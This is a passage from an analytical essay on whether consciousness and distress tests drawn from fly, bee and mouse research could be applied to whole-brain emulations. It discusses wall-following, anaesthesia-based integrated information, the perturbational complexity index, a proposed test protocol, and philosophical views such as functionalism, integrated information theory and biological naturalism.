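If $\tau$ were 10 seconds, doubling the starting level would add about seven seconds.

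This describes the fly neatly, but it also shows that the test is easy to pass. A program with one such variable would react more strongly to repeated threats and take time to return to its baseline. Gibson said in Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?* that the experiments cannot settle whether flies have feelings.

Stressed flies walk closer to the walls of an enclosure, as anxious mice do. Mohammad, Aryal and colleagues used this wall-following to study anxiety-like behaviour in *Ancient Anxiety Pathways Influence Drosophila Defense Behaviors* (2016). Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues extended the work in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (2026). They filmed single flies for ten minutes in circular arenas one centimetre wide. After a day of isolation, hunger and shaking, flies walked more and kept closer to the wall.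 A day with food and company brought both measures back to normal. The effect of a brief shake disappeared within 30 minutes.

Diazepam, which reduces anxiety in people, made the flies follow the wall less without changing how much they walked. So did activating neurons that release a reward-related neuropeptide. But Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues found that flies with less of the protein that clears away serotonin followed the wall less, contrary to what Mohammad and colleagues had reported. Flies may also follow the wall to explore it rather than out of anxiety.

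The simplest way to simulate diazepam in an emulated fly would be to strengthen its inhibitory synapses, because the drug strengthens the effect of the brain's main inhibitory chemical. This could reduce activity across the whole network, and a fly that hardly moves might spend less time at the wall for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore check that the emulated fly follows walls less but walks just as much, as living flies do on the drug. They should also run the body controller without the emulated brain, since a controller that turns only when it hits something could follow walls on its own.

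An emulation might fail this test even if it copied every synapse correctly. Flies depleted of neuropeptides followed the wall less than normal flies. According to *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons*, neurons that release another neuropeptide also let threats change how flies respond to what they see. Neuropeptides can act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron releasing them, so a wiring diagram won't show all their effects.

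The living flies in the comparison also have to match the emulation in strain and sex. Wild-caught flies kept closer to the wall than two inbred laboratory strains, and a single shake changed wall-following in males but not in mated females. A model built from the female map could therefore fail a comparison with male flies even if it behaved just as a female would.

The expected result is different for mice. *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning* describes mice that froze less and explored more over several sessions as they learned that a looming shadow was harmless. An emulated mouse whose internal threat level only rose with each shadow and then decayed would freeze as much in the last session as in the first. The mouse version of the test therefore requires learning, unlike the simplest fly version.

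### Weighing harm against reward

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London let bumblebees choose between feeders heated to 55°C and unheated ones. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones held very sweet syrup, but used them more as the unheated syrup got weaker. Colours marked the feeders, so the bees could use what they had learned to choose a feeder before they felt any heat. This is better evidence of consciousness than the simple trade-offs that the worm *C. elegans* makes.

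A trade-off test that doesn't require learning would be too easy for an emulated fly to pass. If researchers connected a sugar signal to the approach neurons in Minnick and colleagues' model and a heat signal to its avoidance neurons, the fly would tolerate more heat for more sugar. It would meet the fifth criterion through simple addition, and a model of a few dozen neurons could do the same.

Dung describes a more demanding kind of choice, called goal-directed choice, which the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers a better indicator of consciousness. The animal combines what it knows about an action's results with how much it values them at the moment. Researchers could teach an emulated mouse to cross a hot floor for sugar, then feed it sugar elsewhere until it was full. If the mouse's choice is goal-directed, it should immediately become less willing to cross, whereas a mouse acting from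 habit would keep crossing until it found that the sugar was no longer worth the heat.

For this test, the emulation needs memory and a working model of hunger. Without that model, it would keep crossing even if the real mouse's choice was goal-directed. Researchers can check the model by giving the emulation free sugar and seeing whether it eventually stops eating. If it never stops, it isn't ready for the test.

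### Tending injuries

Researchers at Queen Mary University of London also touched bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C. For the next couple of minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other, and more than bees touched with an unheated probe did. The grooming looks like wound-tending because the bees directed it at the injured spot and continued after the probe was gone.

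An emulated fly could easily appear to tend a wound when it is only responding to touch signals. If a damaged antenna kept its touch neurons firing, Eon's software would switch on the grooming routine. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the fly grooms less when they block only its nociceptors, and whether it postpones grooming when something more urgent happens.

Injury also makes flies more sensitive for weeks. In *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019) amputated one middle leg from each fly and later placed the flies on a warm surface. Uninjured flies tolerated 38°C but tried to escape about three times a minute at 42°C. Injured flies began trying to escape at 38°C five days after the amputation. The response peaked after a week and was still present after three weeks. *Astrocyte store-operated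 calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* adapted the method and also found no increase in jumping one day after the injury.

Khuong and colleagues traced the change to the nerve cord, where flies lost about 40% of the cells that release the inhibitory chemical GABA. They found no such loss in the brain. When they prevented the cells from dying, injured flies did not become hypersensitive. The escape response required the brain, but according to *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, nobody knows whether the insect brain influences this kind of sensitisation.

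Hypersensitivity is a weak marker of experience because a change in the nerve cord could alter behaviour without causing pain. People whose spinal cords have been completely cut can still withdraw a leg from something harmful that they don't feel.

Researchers cannot run this test on Eon's model because it has no nerve cord. In a model of the whole nervous system, they could delete 40% of the inhibitory cells in the nerve cord and see whether mild warmth then activated the escape neurons. This would be a good test of Khuong and colleagues' explanation but a poor test for pain, because the researchers would have added the sensitivity themselves. For the sensitivity to develop on its own, the emulation would need rules for when cells die and would have to run for several simulated days after the injury.

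### Brain activity under anaesthesia

Researchers can also compare an animal's brain activity when it is awake and when it is under general anaesthetic. The animal doesn't have to perform a task, so the test suits emulations that can barely control a body.

Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, did this with 13 flies. They took their measure from integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how much the parts of a system influence one another as a whole. They used voltage recordings from 15 points across the fly's brain and analysed four points at a time:

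1. At each moment, they marked each point as high or low compared with its own median voltage.
2. For each of the 16 possible combinations of high and low, they counted how often each point was high four milliseconds later.
3. They replaced some of the influences between points with random noise in the calculation and measured how much the predictions changed.
4. They repeated this for every way of cutting influences in one direction between two parts of the group, and took the smallest change as the group's integrated information.

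Integrated information is zero if signals travel in only one direction, because the system can then be cut somewhere without changing anything. A high value therefore requires feedback. Leung and colleagues calculated integrated information for all 1,365 possible groups of four recording points. It was lower under the anaesthetic isoflurane in 12 of the 13 flies.

They also measured integrated information for all 15 subsets of each group of four points, from single points to the full group. Together, the 15 values distinguished awake from anaesthetised recordings of the same fly better than the single number did. The two methods performed about equally well at classifying recordings from a fly not used to train the classifier. Researchers testing an emulation would face this harder problem if they trained the classifier on living flies.

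The result fits with *Isoflurane Impairs Low-Frequency Feedback but Leaves High-Frequency Feedforward Connectivity Intact*, which found that isoflurane weakens feedback signals in the fly's brain. Mammals respond similarly. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* reports that integrated information fell under anaesthesia in 15 people, five macaques, four marmosets and 43 mice. It did not fall in mice given medetomidine together with isoflurane, so a team that used this combination on an emulated mouse would be relying on a marker that doesn't work in real mice given the same drugs.

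An emulation would allow a better measurement than a living fly because researchers could set the system to each state and watch what follows, as the theory calls for. Leung and colleagues had to use whatever combinations of activity occurred naturally.

The difficult part is simulating the anaesthetic. If researchers imitate isoflurane by weakening feedback connections, integrated information will fall because the measure depends on those connections. They should instead model how the drug affects individual receptors and synapses, using data from living cells, and fix the details of that model before calculating any scores. The emulation also needs background activity, which the Shiu model mostly lacks, because researchers cannot sort the activity at a point into high and low if it never changes.

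### The perturbational complexity index

To calculate the perturbational complexity index, doctors divide the brain's electrical echo of a repeated magnetic pulse into a grid, with a row for each location and a column for each moment, and enter a 1 wherever the activity clearly exceeds its level before the pulse and a 0 elsewhere. A compression algorithm then counts the distinct patterns, $c$, that it needs to describe the grid. For a grid with $L$ entries, of which a proportion $p$ are ones, the index is

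$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c \log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A random grid scores about 1. The score is low if the echo stays in one place or spreads everywhere in the same form, because the grid then compresses easily. It is high only if the echo spreads widely but differs from place to place. In a grid of 10,000 entries, half of them ones, a score of 0.31 corresponds to about 233 distinct patterns, compared with about 750 in a random grid.

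*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto et al., 2016) set the cut-off at 0.31 using 150 people who could report their experiences, some of them with brain injuries. This cut-off separated conscious from unconscious conditions perfectly in that group. Because it was chosen to fit those people, the results from other patients are a fairer check. Of 38 minimally conscious patients, who show unstable but clear signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off. So did nine of 43 patients who had seemed entirely unresponsive. Those nine could be false positives or people whose consciousness doctors had missed.

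Other researchers have adapted the method to rats, using an implanted electrode instead of the magnetic pulse. Arena and colleagues found in 2021 that the echo was more complex in awake rats than in rats under propofol or sevoflurane. The same approach should work for a mouse and its emulation if researchers stimulate and record at the same places in both. They could compare each subject's waking and anaesthetised scores rather than use the human cut-off.

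Goldman and colleagues found the same pattern in a coarse simulation of the human brain, which responded to stimulation with more complex activity in a wake-like state than in a sleep-like one. The model represents whole populations of neurons with a few equations, and hardly anyone would call it conscious. A similar result from an emulation would show that its dynamics resemble those of a waking brain, which is useful for judging fidelity but weak evidence of experience.

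Emulations also create a new source of error. Researchers can compare otherwise identical runs with and without the pulse, and treat every difference as the echo. But in a chaotic network, one extra spike can eventually change the timing of spikes everywhere, so the differences would look irregular and the score would be high even if the pulse had no organised effect. Averaging over many runs with different random numbers would remove most of this error.

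### Which tests the 2026 fly models can take

The table compares the Shiu brain model, which Eon used, with Minnick and colleagues' model of the whole nervous system.

| Test | Shiu brain model | Minnick and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning across a gap | No, it cannot learn | No, it learns only from stimuli that coincide |
| Trade-off using learned cues | No, it cannot learn | Possibly, with odours, but it has no hunger |
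| Trade-off without learning | Yes, but passing means little | Yes, but passing means little |
| Seeking painkillers when injured | No, it cannot learn what brings relief | No, it has no rule for learning from relief |
| Lasting state after a threat | Unlikely, because it lacks slow chemical signals | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Hypersensitivity after injury | No, it has no nerve cord | Only if researchers remove cells by hand |
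| Integrated information under anaesthesia | Only with added background activity and a modelled drug | Only with a modelled drug, and enough background activity |
| Perturbational complexity | Yes, for a single state | Yes, for a single state |

Because the emulations don't learn, they can't be given most of the tests that are hard to pass by accident. Adding a learning rule wouldn't make all of these tests possible, because several also depend on hunger, dopamine or activity that lasts for seconds. For now, the complexity index is the most practical place to start, mainly as a rehearsal. Researchers could use it to compare intact and scrambled models without simulating a punishment.

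### A protocol for three subjects

Learning across a gap, with and without distraction, would be a good first full test for a fly emulation that can learn. Grover and colleagues have worked out the procedure for living flies, and the distracting air puffs help reveal whether an emulation passes for the wrong reason. The test would compare living flies, an intact emulation and an emulation with scrambled wiring.

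1. **Set the emulation's parameters without using this task.** The builders can use recordings of vision, flight and other kinds of learning. They then publish their predictions and stop adjusting the model.
2. **Train living flies in four conditions.** The image and the heat either overlap or have a five-second gap between them, with or without air puffs. With 40 flies in each condition and seven trials per fly, this takes 160 flies.
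3. **Train the intact emulation in the same way.** It gets 40 runs in each condition, with different starting states and random numbers, though these are not equivalent to 40 different flies.
4. **Scramble the part of the brain that bridges the gap.** Researchers shuffle the connections between the ring neurons and their partners, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit. They leave the eyes, heat sensors, flight controls and learning rule alone, and use 40 different scrambles so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky arrangement.
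5. **Check that every subject can take the test.** Each version has to distinguish the two images, respond to heat, steer, and learn when the image and heat overlap. If scrambling destroys any of these abilities, researchers should scramble fewer connections and start again.

The researchers then calculate how much more the puffs disrupt learning across a gap than ordinary learning:

$$D = (P_{\text{gap}} - P_{\text{gap, puffs}}) - (P_{\text{overlap}} - P_{\text{overlap, puffs}})$$

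The scores below are invented to show some possible results. The third row is for an emulation whose programmer added the slowly fading memory described earlier.

| Subject | Overlap | Overlap, puffs | Gap | Gap, puffs | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living flies | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Intact emulation | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Emulation with added memory | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
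| Scrambled emulation | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The intact emulation matches the living flies. The one with the added memory scores highest across the gap, so a team that left out the puffs would have ranked it first. The scrambled emulation still learns when the stimuli overlap but not when a gap separates them, which shows that learning across the gap depends on the copied wiring and not on the learning rule alone. If a scrambled emulation matched the living flies, that would suggest the programmers had supplied the ability outside the copied wiring.

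Researchers should also examine the internal workings of any emulation that passes. As living flies are trained, their ring neurons' activity during the gap oscillates faster, from about 0.5 to 2 cycles a second, and fades more slowly. Blocking Dop2R receptors impairs learning across the gap but not delay conditioning. If the emulation behaves like a fly but shows neither effect, it is solving the task differently.

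To follow Dung's advice about masking, the team could add trials in which a second image immediately follows the T. In people, this can keep the first image out of awareness. The marker would be more convincing if living flies still showed ordinary learning with masked images but not learning across a gap. Nobody yet knows whether masking works in flies, so the team should try it on living ones before adding it to an emulation's test.

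The full procedure would give the intact emulation 1,120 heat punishments, and the scrambled ones another 1,120. The team can avoid many of these by running the checks in step 5 on a few subjects and stopping if the checks fail. Grover and colleagues directly activated a small group of dopamine neurons in living flies instead of applying heat, and the flies still learned to avoid the image. With the same substitution, an emulation wouldn't need accurate heat sensors, but if the fly can feel anything, the activation may be just as unpleasant as the heat.

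## Whether a faithful copy can show that a test detects experience

If an emulated fly matched living flies at every step of the protocol, its builders would have an excellent result but almost no evidence about whether the emulated fly feels the heat. A copy that reproduces all of a fly's functions will pass any test of those functions, whether or not it has experiences.

### Two hypotheses that predict the same result

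Take an emulated mouse that is faithful, meaning that its neurons and body do what a living mouse's would do in the same circumstances. Suppose 95% of living mice pass some consciousness test. The test responds to what the neurons and body do, and the emulation reproduces that. It should therefore pass 95% of the time if it has experiences and 95% of the time if it has none. If $E$ is the hypothesis that it has experiences, Bayes' rule gives

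$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } E \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{0.95}{0.95}$$

Anyone who began at 40% is still at 40%. Passing twenty more tests of this kind wouldn't change that, since each pass multiplies the odds by 1.

In practice nobody would be sure that the emulation was faithful, and a test provides evidence about that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is faithful, and that an unfaithful one would pass only 20% of the time. The chance that a faithful emulation has experiences depends on whether living mice are conscious and whether a perfect copy of a conscious brain would be conscious too. Someone who puts the probabilities at 80% and 50% gets 40%. Suppose the same person gives an unfaithful emulation a 10% chance of having experiences.

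| Probability that the emulation | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| is faithful | 50% | 83% | 6% |
| has experiences | 25% | 35% | 12% |

A pass raises the probability of experience only by raising the probability that the copy is faithful, and the second row can't exceed 40% however many times the copy passes. A failure mainly shows that the copy is poor. It lowers the probability of experience only because this person assumed that poor copies are less likely to have experiences. Someone who gave faithful and unfaithful copies the same 40% chance of experience would stay at 40% whatever the results.

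The same is true of what a human emulation says about itself. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, quotes a respondent who pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about being emulated would still express enthusiasm, "by definition of faithful emulation".

The two hypotheses would predict different results if experience had a physical effect in the brain that the copied rules left out. An emulation without experience would then fail to match the animal in some way. But its builders would treat the discrepancy as a bug, look for a missing hormone or a badly measured synapse, and adjust the model until it matched. The discrepancy would start to count as evidence only if it remained after every reasonable repair.

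Researchers could also measure something that the emulation doesn't copy, such as the brain's physical workings. The mouse and the computer would certainly differ there, but researchers would need to know what experience depends on to tell whether the difference mattered. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, observes that even if a computer could reproduce all human behaviour, only a functionalist view would imply that the emulation was conscious.

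### The functionalist case

Functionalists hold that the right organisation is enough for experience, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each component can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. He argues that any two systems with the same organisation at a fine enough level of detail have the same experiences.

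Chalmers's first argument starts with a person at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replace the others one by one until only chips remain. If the final system has no experiences, they either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually. Vanishing would be a sudden jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature. If they faded, then halfway through, the person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see a tepid pink and insist that it was bright red. Joe would reason as well as anyone, yet be wrong about everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that the experiences did not fade.

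The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might realise he was going blind and hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replied that the brain could not produce this realisation, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before.

That leaves open whether the chips would produce different experiences, such as blue instead of red. If they did, replacing some tenth of the brain would have to change experience enough to notice. Chalmers imagines surgeons installing the chips for that tenth beside the original neurons, with a switch between them. Each flip would change how an apple looks, from red to blue or back, yet the person would notice nothing. He considers this even less believable than Joe's case. He sees no point in running the experiment because "we know what the result will be," namely that the person will report no change.

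Chalmers thinks this report would be hard to seriously dispute as evidence. But, as with Schneider's proposed chip, the person would say the same thing whether or not the experience remained. The argument therefore depends on how implausible it is that a rational person could be so wrong. In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel questions whether this can persuade the people it is aimed at, who doubt that a silicon copy would be conscious. They can explain Joe's mistake in the same way, by pointing out that the chips send normal signals to his remaining neurons.

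The argument is also less direct for flies and mice. Chalmers's claim is about beings that have the concepts to judge their own experiences. As far as anyone knows, a fly makes no such judgements, so a fly with half its neurons replaced would not be mistaken about its experiences. A functionalist has to establish the principle for humans and then make the further assumption, which seems reasonable, that the same law covers flies.

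An emulation on an ordinary computer also differs from a brain made of chips, since its neurons are numbers in memory that processors update. Chalmers tries to show that this difference doesn't matter. He imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work and keeps the records on paper. He thinks the experience survives each step if the organisation does. Many people who accept that a brain made of chips would have experiences will be reluctant to accept that this final system would.

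Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if, under the laws of nature, only neurons, glia and similar materials could realise the required organisation. In that case, no computer copy would have that organisation. The principle also leaves open how much detail an emulation needs. The virtual flies of 2026, with their identical point neurons, leave out so much of a fly's organisation that a committed functionalist could still deny that they have experiences.

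Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that sufficiently faithful human emulations would be conscious. They want a theory of consciousness to help explain why people talk about it. A faithful emulation would talk about its experiences for the same internal reasons as the original person. If the emulation had no experiences, experience would seem to play no part in explaining why people talk about it. This is probably the best reason to favour functionalism about human emulations, but it doesn't carry over to fly emulations, because flies don't talk about experience.

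### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the fly anaesthesia study drew on, leads to a very different conclusion about conventional computers. It holds that experience depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, not on how the system behaves. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives the example of a camera that keeps pointing at a moving dot. People can follow a dot with their eyes too, but that is no reason to think the camera experiences space.

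In *Consciousness* (2014), the theory's founder Giulio Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch apply this to a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They compare it to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the machine. The computer has causal powers of its own, but each element in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny systems, each with little integrated information. Murray Shanahan, who criticises the theory in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), notes that this conclusion holds whatever program the computer runs, even a flawless simulation of a brain. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) argues that a computer can reproduce all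 of a simple network's functions without reproducing its experience.

In the anaesthesia test, an accurate emulation of an awake mouse will score high if researchers calculate integrated information from its emulated neurons. Tononi and Koch would count that score as virtual, like the rest of the simulation. People who trust the measure in living mice because they accept integrated information theory would therefore have to disregard it in emulated ones.

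Whether an emulation is conscious might depend on the hardware it runs on. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Brinz (2026) distinguishes simulations, which share only a mathematical structure with the brain, from duplicates, which share its relevant causal processes. He suggests that some analogue chips could duplicate neural structures as simple models describe them. Under integrated information theory, an emulated fly might be conscious on a brain-like chip but not on a laptop, even though both versions could produce the same results on every test of behaviour or simulated neural activity.

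Kanai and Ma (2026) offer a functionalist reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They object that treating the hardware elements as the relevant units is a choice made from outside the system, and that combinations of those elements might capture the computer's own organisation better. The theory also has an exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious only at the scale where integrated information is greatest. Without that postulate, an emulated brain could have experiences at its own, coarser scale whatever the circuits beneath it were doing. Kanai and Ma don't claim that the postulate is false, and they admit that their own view has no settled way to pick the right scale.

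An emulation can't decide between theories of consciousness. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) argues that no experimental result can disprove integrated information theory to someone who accepts its measure, because they will use the theory to interpret every result. If an emulated mouse squeals, someone who accepts the measure will conclude that squealing doesn't require experience.

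### Views that require life

Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious if it were in some relevant sense alive, but an ordinary computer is not.

The Eon fly brought this disagreement into the news. According to Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, Eon believes that a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, while the neuroscientist Karl Friston calls that inference "a category error". Wright also repeats Seth's comparison with someone who watches a simulated rainstorm and concludes that the computer must be wet inside. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add. The disagreement is over whether experience is more like wetness or addition,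 which neither analogy can settle.

Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues more specifically that consciousness is a "mortal" computation, one that depends on its own hardware and ends when that hardware fails. He thinks this because a brain constantly uses energy to maintain itself, has a physical history that no other brain shares, and wears out. He therefore rejects Chalmers's first step. In his view, a chip might match a neuron's electrical signals for a while, but it could not keep up the long-term regulation that the neuron shares with blood vessels and supporting cells.

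This objection could be about missing detail or about computers as such. If blood flow and metabolism matter because of how they change the brain's signals, builders can add them to the model. If consciousness requires energy to flow through self-maintaining tissue, adding detail won't help, because a computer simulating metabolism doesn't metabolize anything. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, so special hardware might supply some of them.

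Kanai and Ma challenge critics to name what a simulation lacks and explain why consciousness needs it. The challenge is fair to anyone who relies only on the rainstorm analogy, but functionalists need to explain their view too. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they have shown only what follows if consciousness depends on causal organisation, not that it does.

These views determine how strongly the emulated mouse's pass supports the conclusion that it has experiences. Someone certain of functionalism would double the chances of experience in the earlier example, and a pass would then raise the probability from 50% to about 70%. Someone certain that ordinary computers can't be conscious would keep the probability at zero. Even a functionalist can't use the emulation to calibrate the test, because they can be confident that the copy is conscious only if they are already confident that living mice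 are, which the test was supposed to help establish.

### The substitution argument

Perhaps researchers could find the right theory of consciousness by other means and then apply it to emulations. But Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the usual way of testing such theories fails once the subjects include systems like emulations.

In their account, an experimenter collects data, $o$, from a subject. The experimenter applies the theory to the internal part of the data, such as a brain scan, to predict which experiences the subject might be having. The experimenter separately infers an experience from the subject's report or behaviour. If the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

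Now substitute a second system that behaves in the same way but works differently inside, so that the theory makes an incompatible prediction about it:

$$\text{inf}(o) = \text{inf}(o'), \qquad \text{pred}(o) \cap \text{pred}(o') = \varnothing$$

When burned, a living mouse and its emulation both squeal, and the experimenter infers pain in both. Integrated information theory predicts pain only in the living mouse, so if a squeal is good evidence of pain in each, the theory is false. More generally, if an experimenter infers the same experience in two systems and a theory's predictions for them have nothing in common, at least one prediction must conflict with the inference.

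Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary freely while the reports stay the same, either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory of consciousness being tested is already false. A theory could avoid this by making experience depend strictly on what the subject reports. But then its predictions could never conflict with the reports, so no experiment could count against it.

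A faithful emulation is not a substitution against a theory that looks only at functional organisation, because the theory predicts the same experience for the original and the copy. Systems organised very differently can cause problems for such a theory. One example is an enormous table that lists the right response to every possible history of inputs. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), Hoel uses the shortest program that computes the same function as the original. If a theory's predictions change for that program, they conflict with its behaviour, which is the same as the original's. If they never change, the original's inner workings made no difference to them and the theory is trivial. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that a very broad class of functionalist theories allows no substitutions. This protects them from a conflict but may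 leave them open to being called trivial.

Kleiner and Hoel object to the obvious reply, which is to trust reports only from humans, because it would throw away all evidence from animals. An octopus acting as if in pain, for example, could never count against a theory. They also suspect that substitutions exist within human brains, for instance when an experimenter changes brain activity with magnetic pulses without changing what the person reports.

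A narrower restriction, which accepts the behaviour of living animals as evidence of experience but not that of a machine built to reproduce it, is easier to defend. Nobody treats a recorded squeal as evidence that the loudspeaker is in pain. Unlike a recording, an emulation responds to situations that the original animal never met, but a defender of integrated information theory can still deny that its squeals indicate pain. The substitution argument therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does show why emulations are poorly suited to testing theories of consciousness. Researchers would first have to decide whether an emulation's behaviour is evidence of experience.

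### The measurement problem

The same difficulty affects attempts to validate a marker without a theory. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, point out that without a group known to lack consciousness, researchers fall back on comparing conscious and unconscious processing in people, for example by showing them images too briefly to notice.

Browning and Veit argue that comparing conscious with unconscious processing in people is the wrong comparison, because a brain that processes an image unconsciously still belongs to a conscious being and may work quite differently from a system with no consciousness at all. They liken it to studying life by comparing living organisms with dead ones. Dead organisms decompose and living ones don't, so someone might take not decomposing as a sign of life and conclude that rocks are alive. Similarly, if people can link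 stimuli separated by a time gap only when they notice them, this shows a limit on unconscious processing in human brains, but another kind of system might learn the same link without consciousness.

The opposite error is to conclude that a behavior doesn't depend on consciousness when consciousness was needed to learn it. People sometimes drive home and remember nothing of the journey, which suggests that they can drive without consciousness, but they may have needed it to learn to drive. If so, a being without consciousness could never have acquired the habit.

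Learning whether an emulated mouse is conscious would not make a test better at telling conscious systems from unconscious ones. If researchers somehow learned that the mouse had no experiences, they would have the perfect control they had been missing, but it would pass the test as often as a conscious living mouse, which would show that the test does not detect experience. If they learned that it was conscious, they would only have one more conscious subject that behaved like the others.

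The extrapolation problem is less serious for an emulated mouse than for an ordinary machine, because the emulation copies wiring that evolution produced. But Browning and Veit warn that every known case of consciousness comes from related life on Earth, which is effectively a sample of one. An emulation wouldn't add an independent case, because it copies an animal from that same family of life.

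They recommend combining lines of evidence that rest on different assumptions, which is good advice for testing living animals. But functional tests on an emulation all rest on the assumption that copied functions bring experience with them, so agreement among even ten such tests is weak support for it.

### What researchers can still learn

Emulations are much better for identifying bad markers than for confirming good ones. Suppose a brain rhythm appears whenever a mouse is hurt and runs away. Researchers could block every pain signal in the emulation while keeping the emulated mouse running. If the rhythm continued, it would probably be a sign of running, and they could check this in living mice before rejecting it as a marker of distress. Kanai and Ma recommend testing theories in a similar way, by disturbing the variables that are important in a theory and seeing whether the predicted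 effects follow. A failure would count against the theory's account of how the brain works, regardless of whether computers can have experiences.

Emulations with scrambled wiring can show how often a marker appears by accident. If none of 40 emulations, each scrambled differently, shows the marker, the true rate for that kind of scrambling is probably below about 7%. If 12 do, the rate is around 30%, and the marker is weak evidence about the copied wiring. Neither number is the test's false-positive rate for experience, since the scrambled emulations might be conscious.

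Researchers can also use markers to find faults in an emulation without knowing whether it is conscious. If an emulated mouse at rest shows activity that living mice show only when injured, its builders should suspect an error and correct it quickly.

Matching behaviour is not enough for this purpose because, as Kanai and Ma point out, a lookup table could give all the right outputs without anything corresponding to the original's internal states. Researchers should therefore disturb the same neurons in the living and emulated animals and compare the effects. This comparison is a demanding test of fidelity and would give functionalists the most useful evidence about experience that they could get from an emulation.

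### Monitoring distress

The equal-likelihood problem is less of an obstacle for a distress monitor if researchers assume from the start that the emulated mouse is sentient. The monitor then only has to distinguish the mouse's bad states from its other states. Researchers can learn what these states look like by recording living mice with and without an injury, and checking whether painkillers bring the injured ones back to normal.

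Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor built this way sounds an alarm in 90% of painful episodes and 10% of neutral ones, and that an emulated mouse is in pain in one episode out of ten. An alarm then raises the probability of pain from 10% to 50%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. Either result changes the probability of pain, whereas a faithful emulation's pass on a consciousness test could not change the probability that it is conscious.

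Researchers who use the monitor have to assume that the same functional state feels much the same in the copy as in the original. An emulated mouse whose pleasure and pain were swapped would squeal and run away just like any other, so the monitor would indicate pain when the mouse felt pleasure, and vice versa. Chalmers's switch argument supports this assumption for humans, and a swap seems far-fetched, but no recording from the emulation could rule it out.

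A monitor can also use signs that are only weak evidence of sentience. Browning and Veit note that bacteria move away from acid, so avoiding harm doesn't prove that an animal feels anything. But in a mouse already assumed to be sentient, avoidance is useful for monitoring pain if it rises and falls with the pain.

The monitor can be worth using even if nobody is certain that the emulations are sentient. In the earlier calculation, a test cut the chance of severe distress from 20% to 3% among the emulations that a developer runs. The overall risk falls from 8% to 1.2% if an emulation has a 40% chance of being sentient, and from 1% to 0.15% if it has a 5% chance, which is an 85% reduction in both cases. A functionalist and a sceptic can agree on which emulations to stop even if they disagree about how much suffering is at stake.

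The argument for emulating animals before humans is therefore considerably stronger for distress monitors than for consciousness tests. Practice on emulations improves consciousness tests mainly by removing programming errors and bad markers. For distress monitors, researchers can also measure how often an alarm is right, if they accept the assumption about what the copied states feel like. Even then, they need examples of pain and relief from living mice.

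The monitor is least reliable for faulty emulations, which may need it most. A badly copied brain could be in a kind of distress that no living mouse has shown, and a monitor trained on healthy brains might miss it. Damaging an emulation on purpose would produce strange activity, but researchers would not know which of it was painful. For some faults, they could look for living mice with similar brain injuries, test whether painkillers change the animals' behaviour, and add recordings from them to the monitor's training data. Other faults, such as a delay of a few milliseconds in every signal, have no obvious counterpart in living mice. When an emulation's activity departs far from normal and researchers can't explain why, the safest response is to stop the run.

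## Whether findings from flies and mice apply to human emulations

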